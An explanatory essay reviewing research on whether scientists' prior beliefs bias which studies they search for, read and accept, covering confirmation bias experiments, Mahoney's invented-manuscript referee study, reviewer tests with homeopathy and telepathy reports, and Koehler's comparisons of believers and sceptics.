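# Do Scientists' Prior Beliefs Shape Which Studies They Find, Read and Accept?

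## What the question asks, and what is known about people in general

Scientists usually have an opinion about a question before they read the evidence on it. Researchers study whether that opinion changes which studies scientists find, which ones they read and which results they accept. A prior belief is what a person thought about a question, and how firmly, before seeing a given piece of evidence. As early as 1620, Francis Bacon wrote that the human understanding, once it has adopted an opinion, draws everything else in to support it. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychology, notes that Bacon did not exempt the sciences. Psychologists began to test the idea by experiment in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly on students.

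The answer matters for science because referees, the researchers who advise a journal on whether to publish a manuscript, can keep a study out of print. Researchers who write reviews decide which studies doctors and policymakers will hear about.

### Four steps in a review of the evidence

Prior beliefs could influence a scientist at several points, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Suppose a researcher sets out to review whether exercise relieves depression, and is already fairly sure that it does.

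She begins by wording a search, and she may build an answer into it by typing "exercise benefits depression" instead of "exercise depression trial." The search returns several hundred titles, and she must choose which to read. She then judges the quality of each paper she reads, checking whether the sample was large enough and whether too many patients dropped out. A small trial that found no benefit may seem badly run to her, even though she would have accepted it if it had found a large benefit. Last, she decides what to cite. In a systematic review, which finds and selects studies using a stated search and stated rules, this step takes the form of eligibility criteria, the rules for which studies to include.

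The steps affect one another. A scientist cannot judge a paper that her search never returned, and if she judges a paper's quality harshly, she has a respectable reason to leave it out.

Confirmation bias is the broadest of the terms in use here. It means seeking, weighing or recalling evidence in a way that favours what one already believes, so it can apply at all four steps. Nickerson reserves it for selectivity that people do not notice in themselves. A defence lawyer who presents one side on purpose is doing a job, though Nickerson concedes that the line is hard to draw in practice. The narrower terms belong to particular steps:

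- Selective exposure is choosing to look at material that agrees with one's view over material that does not. It concerns the choice of what to read.
- Disconfirmation bias is examining evidence against one's view more harshly than evidence for it. It concerns the judgement of quality.
- Selective citation is citing the studies that support a position and leaving out relevant ones that do not. It concerns the last step.

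People can also search one-sidedly when they have no stake in the answer. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing further triplets. Many guess "successive even numbers" and then propose only successive even numbers. Each time they hear that the triplet fits, so they never learn that the rule might be any three numbers in increasing order. Wording a search around the expected answer seems similar. The parallel is loose, since a search for benefits can still turn up a trial that found none. Direct evidence has to come from experiments on search terms.

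### Judging evidence one dislikes

Most later work on how people judge evidence goes back to *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states changed their laws, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without the penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a difference in ratings could not simply reflect a better method. For each study, the students saw the result first, then a description of the method with criticisms of it. They rated how well conducted and how convincing each study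 was, on scales from −8 to 8.

On average, supporters of the death penalty rated the convincingness of the study that found deterrence at 1.4 and the study that found none at −1.8. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and 0.1. Ratings of how well the researchers had done the work split the same way. This part of the experiment held up well when Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online. The gap in convincingness between the two studies was 4.1 points among supporters and 2.2 among opponents, compared with 3.2 and 2.2 in the original.

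Lord and his co-authors also claimed that reading the same mixed evidence pushes opposing sides further apart, which is called attitude polarization. This second claim became more famous than the first but has held up less well. In their study, supporters of the death penalty said the evidence had made them more favourable to it, and opponents said it had made them less so. One weakness is that the students were reporting their own change of mind. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on capital punishment in what people reported, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication has found it by comparing attitudes measured before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization after mixed evidence occurs but is infrequent.

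Another problem is that all 48 students read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock included one in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, randomly assigning nearly 700 people to different pairs of reports on the death penalty. Some pairs supported the claim that it deters crime, some opposed it, and some were mixed or inconclusive. Compared with two reports against deterrence, two reports in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the penalty. People's support for the penalty changed less, but it did not move against the evidence.

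Views might harden only when people care deeply about them. Velez and Liu (2025) tested this in *Confronting Core Issues* by having the language model GPT-3 write arguments against each participant's most important political position. Views hardened when the arguments were vitriolic but not when they were civil.

A person can rate an unwelcome study poorly and still move some way towards its conclusion. A low rating from a referee therefore doesn't prove that the referee is closed-minded, although it may still get the paper rejected.

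### Where the extra scrutiny goes

Lord and colleagues supposed that people take agreeable evidence at face value and look for faults in the rest. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, turned this into a testable model. In their model, reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, the reader more or less stops there. If it clashes with them, the reader deliberately searches memory again for material against it. This second search takes time and turns up mostly objections, which lower the reader's rating of the argument. Edwards and Smith therefore predicted that the amount people recall would depend on which argument they were reading. If people simply remembered more facts on their own side, they would recall about the same amount for either argument.

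In the first experiment, 54 undergraduates read 14 one-line arguments, one for each side of seven issues. The researchers had recorded the students' opinions four to six weeks earlier. One argument was, in effect, that the death penalty should stay because an executed person can never commit another crime. The researchers told the students to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise, and to ignore whether it was true. On five of the seven issues, the students rated arguments they disagreed with as much weaker, often about half as strong, and spent longer reading them. The students later listed their thoughts about one conclusion on each issue, and those who rejected the conclusion raised more objections than those who accepted it.

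The effect did not appear on the other two issues, death sentences for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these. That explanation is rather weak, because self-rated knowledge averaged 2.48 on a four-point scale for both issues and only 2.50 for adoption by gay and lesbian couples, where the bias was clear.

The second experiment controlled better for knowledge. Edwards and Smith chose 85 students with middling scores on a test of facts about the death penalty and gave them a single argument against it. Students who disagreed with the argument listed 5.2 thoughts on average, and those who agreed listed 3.5. Among those who disagreed, students with strong feelings produced more objections than students whose views were equally extreme but less emotional. They were also more likely to repeat an objection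 in different words. Edwards and Smith do not regard all of this as irrational, since an argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to contain a mistake, but counting the same objection twice is harder to defend.

Both liberals and conservatives seem to have these habits. Ditto, Chen and colleagues (2019) defend a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that found similar levels of partisan bias in the two groups. Their critics reply that such experiments measure rational updating rather than bias, an objection that applies at least as strongly to scientists.

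### Choosing what to read

Experiments on selective exposure let participants choose what to read, whereas researchers mostly made that choice in the experiments described so far. A participant first states an opinion or makes a decision, for instance on whether a defendant is guilty or whether to renew a store manager's contract. The researcher then offers a list of articles on the subject, usually as titles or short summaries. Typically half of them support the participant's position and half contradict it, and the most common list has only two of each. The participant marks the ones they want to read, and the researcher counts how many of each kind they chose.

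The count is informative because the split is even. People who get only their own views from friends and newspapers will read mostly material they agree with, even if they have no preference for it. The same goes for a scientist whose whole department works within one theory.

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 such studies, covering 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 people. The average preference for agreeable material was moderate, at d = 0.36, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. In terms of odds, people were 1.92 times as likely to choose agreeable material as disagreeable. The effect varied widely with the circumstances.

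| Condition | Preference for agreeable material (d) | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Issue touches the person's lasting values | 0.51 | 120 |
| Issue does not touch them | 0.24 | 180 |
| Low confidence in one's own view | 0.45 | 40 |
| High confidence in one's own view | 0.23 | 36 |
| Closed-minded participants | 0.69 | 6 |
| Open-minded participants | 0.11 | 6 |
| Agreeable material comes from a poor source | 0.00 | 23 |
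| Agreeable material is more useful for the task | 0.54 | 17 |
| Disagreeable material is more useful for the task | −0.39 | 11 |

The last row, the most relevant here, covers people who had reason to learn the other side's case, such as those who expected to debate the issue. They preferred information that challenged their view, about as strongly as people usually prefer information that supports it. The figure comes from only 11 groups, so its exact size is uncertain. Hart and colleagues found no reliable drop in the usual preference on issues with important personal consequences, where people also had something to gain from the right answer.

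The preference for supporting articles disappeared when the articles came from novices. Hart and colleagues take this as a sign that the preference is defensive, since weak opposing evidence is not threatening. But in nearly all the studies the articles on both sides were of similar quality, so we cannot tell from the figures whether people avoid good opposing evidence or seek out good supporting evidence.

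It is uncertain how far these findings apply to literature reviews. University students made up 84% of the groups. The 13 groups drawn from other or mixed populations showed a stronger preference, at 0.66, which does not support the idea that the preference fades with age. Picking two articles out of four is also very different from screening several hundred abstracts against written rules. And participants in the standard design did not have to word a search, because the researcher had already drawn up the list.

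People who choose sources they agree with may also argue against those they don't. Taber and Lodge found both habits in the same pair of experiments, on affirmative action and gun control, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006).

### Why scientists might differ

Given the conditions that Hart and colleagues identified, scientists could do better than students or worse. The researcher reviewing exercise and depression has a practical use for contrary trials, because a critic will mention any that she missed. If long experience makes her confident in her view, that should also weaken her preference for agreeable material. But she may have spent ten years publishing on the benefits of exercise and be strongly committed to that view. In the studies that varied commitment, the preference for agreeable material rose from 0.15 among the least committed to 0.43 among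 the most.

Knowledge can likewise help or harm a scientist's judgment. A specialist can spot a real flaw that a student would miss, but she also has many more objections to raise against a result she dislikes. In Edwards and Smith's model, the bias comes from searching for objections.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that "organized scepticism" is a norm of science, meaning that scientists accept a claim only after peers have tested it against evidence and logic. The textbook chapter *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* treats peer review and independent replication as ways of doing this. Because these safeguards operate across a group, they can work even if every scientist in it is biased, provided that the biases differ. They offer much less protection when a whole field believes the same thing.

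The chapter describes a 2007 survey by Anderson and colleagues in which US scientists endorsed Merton's norms, admitted that they did not always follow them, and thought that other scientists followed them even less. When the researcher Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who worked on the Apollo moon landings, everyone in the first round called the idea of the emotionally disinterested scientist naive. One said that a good scientist will change a theory if most of the evidence goes against it, but is basically looking to defend it. Several thought this commitment was useful because without it nobody would persist with a difficult idea, and a promising theory might be abandoned before anyone had tested it properly.

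In 1979 the psychologist Michael Mahoney reviewed the evidence and concluded that nobody had yet shown scientists to be more logical than other people in how they conduct and interpret their work. This leaves open the possibility that they are. Mahoney had already tried to gather some of the missing evidence by sending referees versions of the same study with opposite results.

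## Referees shown the same study with opposite results

We can learn little about a referee's biases from the papers she has rejected, because the ones she disagreed with may have been worse. So researchers invent a study and write more than one version of it. The versions have identical introductions and methods, but the result fits what the referee probably believes in one and contradicts it in another. Each referee receives one version at random and usually takes it for a real manuscript. If those who read the contrary version rate the method lower on average, the method can't be the reason.

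The design differs from the death-penalty experiment in two ways. Each of Lord and colleagues' students read both studies, but each referee reads only one version, so researchers compare different groups of referees. The students had also stated their views beforehand, whereas most researchers who test referees infer the referees' views from their field.

### A study of reward that never took place

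Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, picked a dispute in which he could guess which side a referee was on. Behaviourist psychologists were using rewards, such as prizes for schoolwork, to change people's behaviour. Critics, including Mark Lepper, who later co-wrote the death-penalty study, argued that this could backfire. A child who wins prizes for solving puzzles, for example, may come to value the puzzles less and lose interest once the prizes stop. Nearly all behaviourists rejected the argument and said that rewards often increase interest.

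Mahoney wrote a short report of an invented experiment on preschool children, who had wooden puzzles and books to play with. After two weeks of observation, some of the children spent four weeks earning toys for solving more puzzles. Others had the same puzzles and books but won nothing, and the rest had no access to them. After a six-week break, every child could play with everything for four weeks without prizes, which would show whether the children who had won toys had lost interest.

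The report went out in five versions:

- Agreeable results: the data supported the use of rewards.
- Contrary results: Mahoney swapped the data of the rewarded children with the data of those who had played without prizes, so the same numbers now counted against rewards.
- No results: the referee saw only the introduction and method.
- Mixed results with an agreeable discussion: the data were ambiguous, and the discussion claimed that rewards had done no harm.
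- Mixed results with a contrary discussion: the data were just as ambiguous, and the discussion claimed that rewards had undermined interest.

In the mixed data, one group's interest was higher but seemed to be falling, so a reader could argue for either conclusion. The versions with clear results had no discussion section.

Mahoney took 75 referees from the 1974 guest referee list of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a strongly behaviourist journal, and assigned 15 at random to each version. He told them the article was for a book on current issues in behaviour modification and that any missing parts were still in preparation. One of the journal's associate editors had judged the introduction and method good enough for the journal. The manuscript named no authors, and its bibliography was evenly split between work for and against behaviour modification.

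Sixty-seven referees sent in reviews, and many had put in real effort. One wrote almost 2,000 words, and another did an analysis of variance by hand on the invented data. After Mahoney told them the truth, 57 answered a follow-up questionnaire, and only four had been at all suspicious. Most of the reviews therefore probably reflect how the referees normally worked.

### What the referees thought of it

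Referees rated the parts of the manuscript from poor to good and recommended acceptance, acceptance with minor or major revisions, or rejection. Mahoney converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 6, where a recommendation of 2 means major revisions and 4 means minor ones.

| Version | Referees | Method | Data presentation | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed a misprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
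| Agreeable results | 12 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contrary results | 14 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71.4% |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | – | 4.5 | 3.4 | 35.7% |
| Mixed results, agreeable discussion | 13 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 53.8% |
| Mixed results, contrary discussion | 14 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 28.6% |

Referees who read the agreeable results rated the method 4.2 on average, slightly better than adequate, while those who read the contrary results rated the same method 2.4, not far above marginal. The average recommendation was 3.2 for the agreeable results, which pointed to publication after revision, and 1.8 for the contrary results, which pointed to major revisions or rejection.

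The written comments differed as much as the scores. One referee, shown results that agreed with their views, called the paper "a very fine study" and doubted that the discussion section, which they had not seen, could be far wrong. Another, shown contrary results, found so many problems that it was "difficult to decide where to begin," and could not think what a discussion section might say to save the paper.

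Referees considered the topic about equally worthwhile in every version, rating it about 5, so those who read the contrary results did not mark everything down. But among the referees who saw clear results, ratings of the method had a correlation of 0.94 with recommendations. These referees may have based their recommendations on the method, or they may have decided what to recommend first and scored the method to match. We can't determine which from the correlation.

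Positive-outcome bias, the tendency to favour studies that report an effect over studies that report none, is a possible alternative explanation in experiments of this kind. It does not easily explain the gap here, because both versions reported effects, in opposite directions.

### A penalty or a bonus

The version without results gives some idea of how referees rated the study before they knew its outcome. Their average recommendation was 3.4, close to the 3.2 for agreeable results and well above the 1.8 for contrary ones. Ratings of scientific contribution followed the same pattern, at 4.5, 4.3 and 2.4. On these figures, contrary results lowered the ratings a great deal and agreeable results did not raise them, as one would expect from disconfirmation bias, the harsher scrutiny of unwelcome evidence.

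The method ratings fit this pattern less well. Referees rated the method 3.4 when the paper had no results, which is 0.8 lower than when the results agreed with their views and 1.0 higher than when the results contradicted them. At face value, agreeable results raised the rating about as much as contrary results lowered it.

The version without results is also an imperfect baseline. Referees complained about judging half an article, and often praised it on the assumption that the rest would be sound. The incomplete paper may therefore have scored higher than it deserved, which would make the penalty for results that contradicted referees' views look larger than it was and hide a bonus for results that supported them. Mahoney's evidence suggests a penalty, but I think it is weak evidence that there was no bonus.

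### The misprint

A mistake in the method section also gave Mahoney a test he had not planned. The section said that eight children had been divided into threes, which is impossible, but the results table showed 12, the number he had intended.

Only 3 of the 12 referees who read the agreeable results pointed out the mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the contrary results. This is useful evidence because the number of children was wrong whatever a referee thought about rewards, while a low rating for method is a matter of opinion. The difference also fits Edwards and Smith's model, in which readers search harder for faults when they disagree.

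The more critical referees were right about the misprint. If the explanation is correct, the referees who read the agreeable version let the journal down by missing a fault they could have found. Extra scrutiny may be good for unwelcome papers, but a field that checks its own side's work less carefully will end up with more mistakes in the work it trusts.

This result is fragile, though. The difference barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and would have fallen short if one more referee who read the agreeable version had mentioned the error. Mahoney could count only the referees who wrote about the error. A referee about to recommend acceptance might notice a wrong number and assume that a copy editor would fix it, while one arguing for rejection has good reason to mention it.

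The results from the mixed versions also don't fit the pattern. Four of the 14 referees who read a discussion attacking rewards caught the error, compared with 7 of the 13 who read a discussion defending rewards. If disliking a conclusion makes referees search harder, the first group should have caught it more often. Referees can also find more errors for reasons other than belief. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers detected more errors when the same paper reported no difference between treatments.

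### How much weight the experiment can bear

Mahoney's main comparison used 26 people. Referees shown agreeable results and those shown contrary ones differed by about 0.8 of a standard deviation in both their method ratings and their recommendations, which is a large difference for psychology. But with groups this small, a difference had to be about that large to be statistically significant, so a significant result is likely to overestimate the true effect.

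The printed confidence intervals should show the range of plausible sizes for each gap, but they don't, because Mahoney centred them on the test statistics instead of the differences between the averages. With the centre corrected, the interval for the method rating runs from about 0.1 to 3.5 points on a scale 6 points long, so the true gap could be trivial or more than half the length of the scale.

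Another problem with the method ratings is that an overall test found no significant difference among the five versions, although the direct comparison of agreeable with contrary results did. That comparison is legitimate because Mahoney planned it in advance, but the difference was only just significant. The overall tests for recommendations, data presentation and scientific contribution were much clearer. There is therefore better evidence that the study's results affected what referees recommended than that they changed referees' opinion of the method.

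The mixed versions contributed a good deal to those clearer tests, and their ratings don't fit a simple account in which referees favour whatever agrees with their beliefs. If the referees were mainly defending behaviourism, ambiguous data with a discussion in favour of rewards should have done better than clear data against rewards. It did worse, with an average recommendation of 0.5 against 1.8. The discussion made no reliable difference to any rating. These referees evidently disliked unclear data, whichever side it was meant to help. A firm belief can also count against a paper that supports it, as when one referee objected to the discussion favouring rewards because the idea that rewards undermine interest was too flimsy to be worth disproving.

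Mahoney is also well known for reporting that referees hardly agreed. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, he gives −0.07 for the relevance of the topic, 0.03 for the method and 0.30 for the recommendation. The referees had predicted about 0.7. But his figures match what one gets by converting the tests of difference between the five versions into correlations, so they seem to measure how far the versions differed compared with the spread among referees who read the same one. The topic and method were identical in all five versions, so fair referees would score close to zero on both even if they largely agreed.

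The spread of the ratings is a better guide, and it shows real disagreement. Referees who read the contrary results gave the method an average rating of 2.4, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so some must have thought the method good and others poor. Among those who saw no results, the standard deviation was 2.2, so referees varied a great deal even when no result could have swayed them. With a dozen or so referees in each group, a few unusually harsh or generous ones could shift an average noticeably.

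As a remedy, Mahoney suggests having referees judge a study's relevance and method before they see its results. That would stop the results from influencing the verdict, but an author's chances would still depend heavily on who happened to review the paper. Mahoney saw this problem, and added that training referees to agree might only teach them to share the same bias.

### What the referees believed

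Mahoney never asked the referees what they thought about rewards. He assumed that people who reviewed for a behaviourist journal held the usual behaviourist view. Most of them probably did, but perhaps not all. One referee who saw no results wrote that the study would be worth publishing only if the rewarded children got worse, which was the finding that behaviourists were supposed to dislike. Misjudging some referees' views would not by itself create a gap between the versions. If some referees welcomed the contrary result, the gap among those who did hold the behaviourist view should have been larger than the one Mahoney measured.

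A more serious problem is that Mahoney sent nothing to psychologists who thought that rewards do harm. If they too had preferred the version in which rewards worked, the explanation would have to be something about the results themselves, perhaps that one pattern looked more plausible to psychologists of any school. Belief would be by far the best explanation if they had preferred the other version. The death-penalty experiment included people on both sides, which makes its ratings easier to interpret even though its participants were students.

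Mahoney's results are what one would expect if referees' beliefs influence their judgments, and it would be surprising if beliefs had no influence. But the experiment is too small to show how strong the influence is, and its design cannot rule out other reasons for preferring one result.

### Astrology and homeopathy

Goodstein and Brazis had used a similar design in 1970. They gave psychologists studies of astrology that differed only in their result, one with evidence for it and one with evidence against it, and the psychologists were more critical of the study that supported it. As in Mahoney's experiment, there was no group of believers for comparison. Most psychologists very probably doubt astrology, so presuming their belief is less of a problem here.

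It is harder to say whether the psychologists did anything wrong. Goodstein and Brazis complained that psychologists applied a double standard, making unusually harsh demands of research in borderline areas. Bishop, in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, replies that it is reasonable to use prior knowledge and to ask for stronger evidence when a claim is extraordinary. (Bishop's lecture states the result the other way round, but this looks like a slip, since the defence only makes sense if the psychologists were harsher on the evidence for astrology.) The same defence is less convincing for Mahoney's referees, because psychologists still disagreed about whether prizes put children off puzzles, and neither answer was extraordinary.

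Experiments on unconventional medicine varied the treatment instead. Edzard Ernst and Karl Resch, who had published an experiment on reviewer bias in 1994, ran a larger one with the nutrition researcher John Garrow in 2000. They invented a placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant and wrote it up in two versions. The patients took hydroxycitrate, which the researchers treated as an orthodox drug, in one version and homeopathic sulphur in the other. Everything else was the same, including the results.

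Ernst writes in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?* that the researchers found 398 reviewers by searching Medline, a database of medical papers. The journalist Geoff Watts describes how they kept up the deception. Garrow, who edited the *European Journal of Clinical Nutrition*, sent the paper out on the journal's headed notepaper. The paper's listed authors had the names of real Viennese researchers with the initials changed, and their institute was an invented addition to Austria's many Ludwig Boltzmann institutes. Only one reviewer seems to have detected the deception, after colleagues received what looked like the same paper with slight differences.

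Reviewers rated the homeopathic version as significantly less important. In the 141 usable forms, the odds of a favourable importance rating were about three times as high for the orthodox drug, but the confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 8.25, so the data are also compatible with almost no difference. Reviewers also scored eight separate aspects of the paper, including its method, discussion and reliability, and the two versions did not differ significantly on any of them. Watts concludes that reviewers found no specific faults in the homeopathic paper and followed a gut dislike.

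This is nearly the reverse of what happened to the method ratings in Mahoney's experiment, and it comes from a much larger sample. For reviewers looking for respectable reasons to mark down a paper they disliked, the method would have been the obvious place to start. They seem to have judged the work fairly and still thought less of it. The belief that homeopathy probably doesn't work is a weak defence of their lower importance ratings, because the bottom of the scale was "trivial even if true," so reviewers were meant to set that doubt aside. If a homeopathic remedy really did suppress appetite, the finding would not be trivial.

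Garrow was surprised that the gap was so small. He thought that a sound trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of acceptance at an orthodox journal, and that journals publish few such trials because researchers run few. The experiment suggests that reviewers are not rejecting many good studies of homeopathy. But it does not measure how many such studies exist, and a modest disadvantage could still matter at a journal that rejects most submissions.

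A critic of the experiment, in The Scientist's *Biased Reviewers?*, asked whether there was any scientific rationale for using the unconventional treatment for obesity, and accused the researchers of provoking rejection by advertising it as unconventional. The accusation seems unfair, because the manuscript named a remedy, as any trial report would. The question about rationale is a good one, because changing the treatment also changes how much earlier evidence there is for it, how familiar it is and how many readers would care about it. Any of these could lower a rating for importance.

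Changing the topic therefore tests something different from changing the result. A reviewer who thinks that homeopathy is a waste of time may mark down every trial of it, including those that support her view by finding no benefit. Such a prejudice against the subject could keep good work out of print, but it is not a preference for findings that agree with her. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed another pair of versions with the opposite result. If reviewers were defending their beliefs, they should have rated the homeopathic trial higher when it found no benefit.

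Experiments like this depend on deceiving unpaid reviewers. Robin Fox, who edited the journal that published the homeopathy experiment, objected in the same issue that editors and reviewers need to trust each other. Ernst thought the objection was fair. Garrow asked how else anyone could learn how peer review works.

### Changing the topic and measuring belief

Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010), in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, looked at both the subject of a study and its result, and reported further evidence of confirmation bias within scientific psychology. An abstract gives much less detail about the method than a manuscript does, so readers may have to rely more on what they already think about the subject. Ratings of abstracts could therefore overstate the bias in a full review, but they may be a fair guide to how researchers choose what to read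 from search results.

Butzer (2020), in *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, also used abstracts but added a measure of belief. The 100 participants had a background in psychology but did not have to be referees. Half read an abstract that presented its findings as parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy, and the other half read a virtually identical abstract that presented them as neuroscience. Participants gave the neuroscience version higher ratings for strength of findings, validity and reliability.

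By itself this has the same weakness as the homeopathy experiment, since only the topic changed. But participants also filled in a questionnaire on what Butzer calls transcendentalism, which covers beliefs and experiences about parapsychology, consciousness and the nature of reality. Among people who read the parapsychology abstract, those with higher scores rated it more favourably. They had all read the same abstract, so the difference in ratings must come from the readers.

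Beliefs about parapsychology may not explain the difference in ratings. Butzer could assign the abstracts at random but not the beliefs, and people who score high on transcendentalism may differ in other ways, such as how strictly they judge research in general. One way to check is to give the same people a study that finds no evidence of telepathy. High scorers who judge all research leniently would rate it highly too, while those who favour results that fit their beliefs would mark it down. Jonathan Koehler had already made this kind of comparison in the early 1990s, with parapsychologists and sceptical scientists.

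## Experiments that compare believers with sceptics

Koehler sent reports of a telepathy experiment to people who believed in telepathy and people who did not. In some reports the experiment found evidence for telepathy, and in others it found none. When researchers test only one side, as Mahoney did with behaviourists, that side may prefer a result simply because it looks more plausible to everyone. That explanation fails if each side prefers the result that fits its beliefs.

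### What a second camp adds

Suppose believers in telepathy give 5 out of 7 to a report that finds evidence of it, and 4 to an otherwise identical report that finds none. Sceptics give the same reports 3 and 4.5. Believers favour the report they agree with by 1 point and sceptics by 1.5, an average of 1.25. Koehler called this kind of gap an agreement effect, meaning that people rate a study as better when its result agrees with their prior belief.

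Suppose everyone also gives an extra half point to any study that finds an effect. The report that finds telepathy now gets 5.5 from believers and 3.5 from sceptics. The believers' gap grows to 1.5 and the sceptics' gap shrinks to 1, but the average is still 1.25. Testing only believers would therefore overestimate the effect of belief, and testing only sceptics would underestimate it. Differences in strictness also cancel out. If sceptics take a point off every report about telepathy, the gap between their two ratings stays the same.

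The design is less useful for showing which camp is more biased. In the example, the sceptics looked more biased at first, but the believers looked more biased after the extra half point, even though neither side's reaction to agreement had changed.

Researchers also have to vary the result because, as MacCoun (1998) points out in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, when two groups judge the same evidence differently, the difference does not show which group is wrong, and both could be. For example, the psychologist Scott Plous gave students, military cadets and antinuclear activists information about a nuclear breakdown that had ended without disaster. Opponents of nuclear technology felt less safe afterwards, while supporters felt safer. At least one side must have misread the event, but the experiment does not show which.

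Another problem is that researchers cannot randomly assign people to be parapsychologists. A parapsychologist may have a career that depends on telepathy being real, and she may favour a result both because she believes it and because she wants it to be true. Wanting a result can itself affect how people respond to it. In an experiment by Ditto and Lopez that MacCoun describes, students took a medical test for an invented enzyme that they thought might be dangerous. Those who tested positive were more than twice as likely to repeat the test as those who tested negative. One way to separate belief from a person's other circumstances is to create the belief in the laboratory.

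### Beliefs created in the laboratory

In the first of two experiments in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Koehler gave 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences either a weak or a strong belief about each of two issues. He made up the issues so that nobody could already have an opinion on them. The students then evaluated research reports that agreed or disagreed with their new beliefs. Some of the reports contained high-quality evidence and others low-quality evidence.

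The students gave more favourable ratings to reports they agreed with, and this effect was larger among those with strong beliefs. Outside the laboratory, people who are sure of a view often also know more about the subject and have more to lose by changing their minds, so it is hard to tell which of these influences their judgment. Koehler controlled how strong the students' beliefs were, so the larger effect among strong believers is good evidence that belief itself changes how people rate a study.

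It also suggests that the effect doesn't depend on ambition or loyalty, since the issue was fictional and no student had a reputation tied to it. MacCoun distinguishes "cold" bias, which can affect people who are trying hard to be accurate, from "hot" bias, which comes from wanting a particular answer. Koehler's students had little reason to want either answer, so most of their bias was probably cold.

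Scientists judging work in their own field may have both kinds, so the experiment could understate the problem. It could also overstate it, because a student who has just learned about an invented issue has only the experimenter's information, while a working scientist usually knows some of the evidence against her own view.

Koehler explains the gap by suggesting that scientists tend to assume a study was properly carried out when they agree with its findings, and become sceptical when they don't. The graduate students had not been especially harsh about the reports they disagreed with. If this explanation is right, part of the agreement effect is leniency towards welcome results, which Mahoney's figures could neither establish nor rule out. Leniency is harder for a field to notice than harshness, because authors complain about unfair reviews but nobody complains about an easy acceptance.

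### A telepathy experiment sent to both sides

For the second experiment, Koehler compiled a mailing list from the addresses of parapsychological and sceptical organisations. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blogger's account of the study, says the materials went to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics.

Each person received a report of a hypothetical but typical ganzfeld experiment, the standard laboratory test of telepathy. A receiver relaxes with halved table-tennis balls over the eyes and steady noise in headphones, while a sender in another room concentrates on a picture. The receiver describes whatever comes to mind, and a judge tries to pick the sender's picture from a set, usually of four. Parapsychologists count a success rate clearly above one in four as evidence for telepathy.

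Koehler wrote four main versions, combining a positive or negative result with a good or bad method. The methods differed in how the experimenters made random choices, how they kept the sender and receiver apart, and whether the judges knew which picture was correct. A receiver who could hear the sender through a wall, for example, could get information without telepathy. Some parapsychologists instead received a version with a good or bad method and no results. Everyone answered nine questions on a seven-point scale and then some open questions.

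Believers and sceptics both rated the study more favourably when its result matched their beliefs, so a general preference for one result cannot explain the ratings.

The survey is good evidence that both sides had an agreement effect, but weak evidence that the effect was larger among the sceptics. Theirs was somewhat larger, which MacCoun calls intriguing because of their reputation for being hard-nosed. But the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), so chance could fairly easily have produced it. The comparison also has the same weakness as the invented example. If both groups found the negative result slightly more credible, perhaps out of ordinary caution about surprising claims, the sceptics' gap would grow and the parapsychologists' gap would shrink.

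Most of the written comments were negative, and the good versions did not attract significantly fewer negative comments than the bad ones. Sceptics were less critical of the good method than of the bad one, while parapsychologists criticised both about equally. The blogger finds this odd, given how much the result had influenced the sceptics' ratings, and suggests that sceptics who gave a low mark could not justify it in detail. But the comments and ratings may be consistent, since a sceptic can acknowledge that the randomisation was sound and still give the study a lower mark for finding telepathy.

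### Who replied, and to what

Only 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics returned the questionnaire, so about 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics took part. That is roughly ten sceptics for each version of the report. With groups that small, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Low response rates can also distort the comparison. People who answer a questionnaire about telepathy are probably those who care most about it, and they may be more partisan than their colleagues. On the other hand, the report came with the questionnaire, so people could read it before deciding whether to reply. If the sceptics most annoyed by a positive result didn't reply, the harshest ratings would be missing and the agreement effect would look smaller than it was. It is hard to say which distortion was larger. Mahoney had far less of this problem because most of the referees replied, but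 they thought they were judging a real article.

Koehler identified believers and sceptics by the organisations they belonged to. This is probably safe for telepathy, since few people join a sceptics' society without being sceptical, but it would be riskier for other topics. MacCoun was surprised to learn from surveys that most scientists sponsored by tobacco companies accept that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. A researcher who inferred these scientists' beliefs from their funding would have misclassified many of them.

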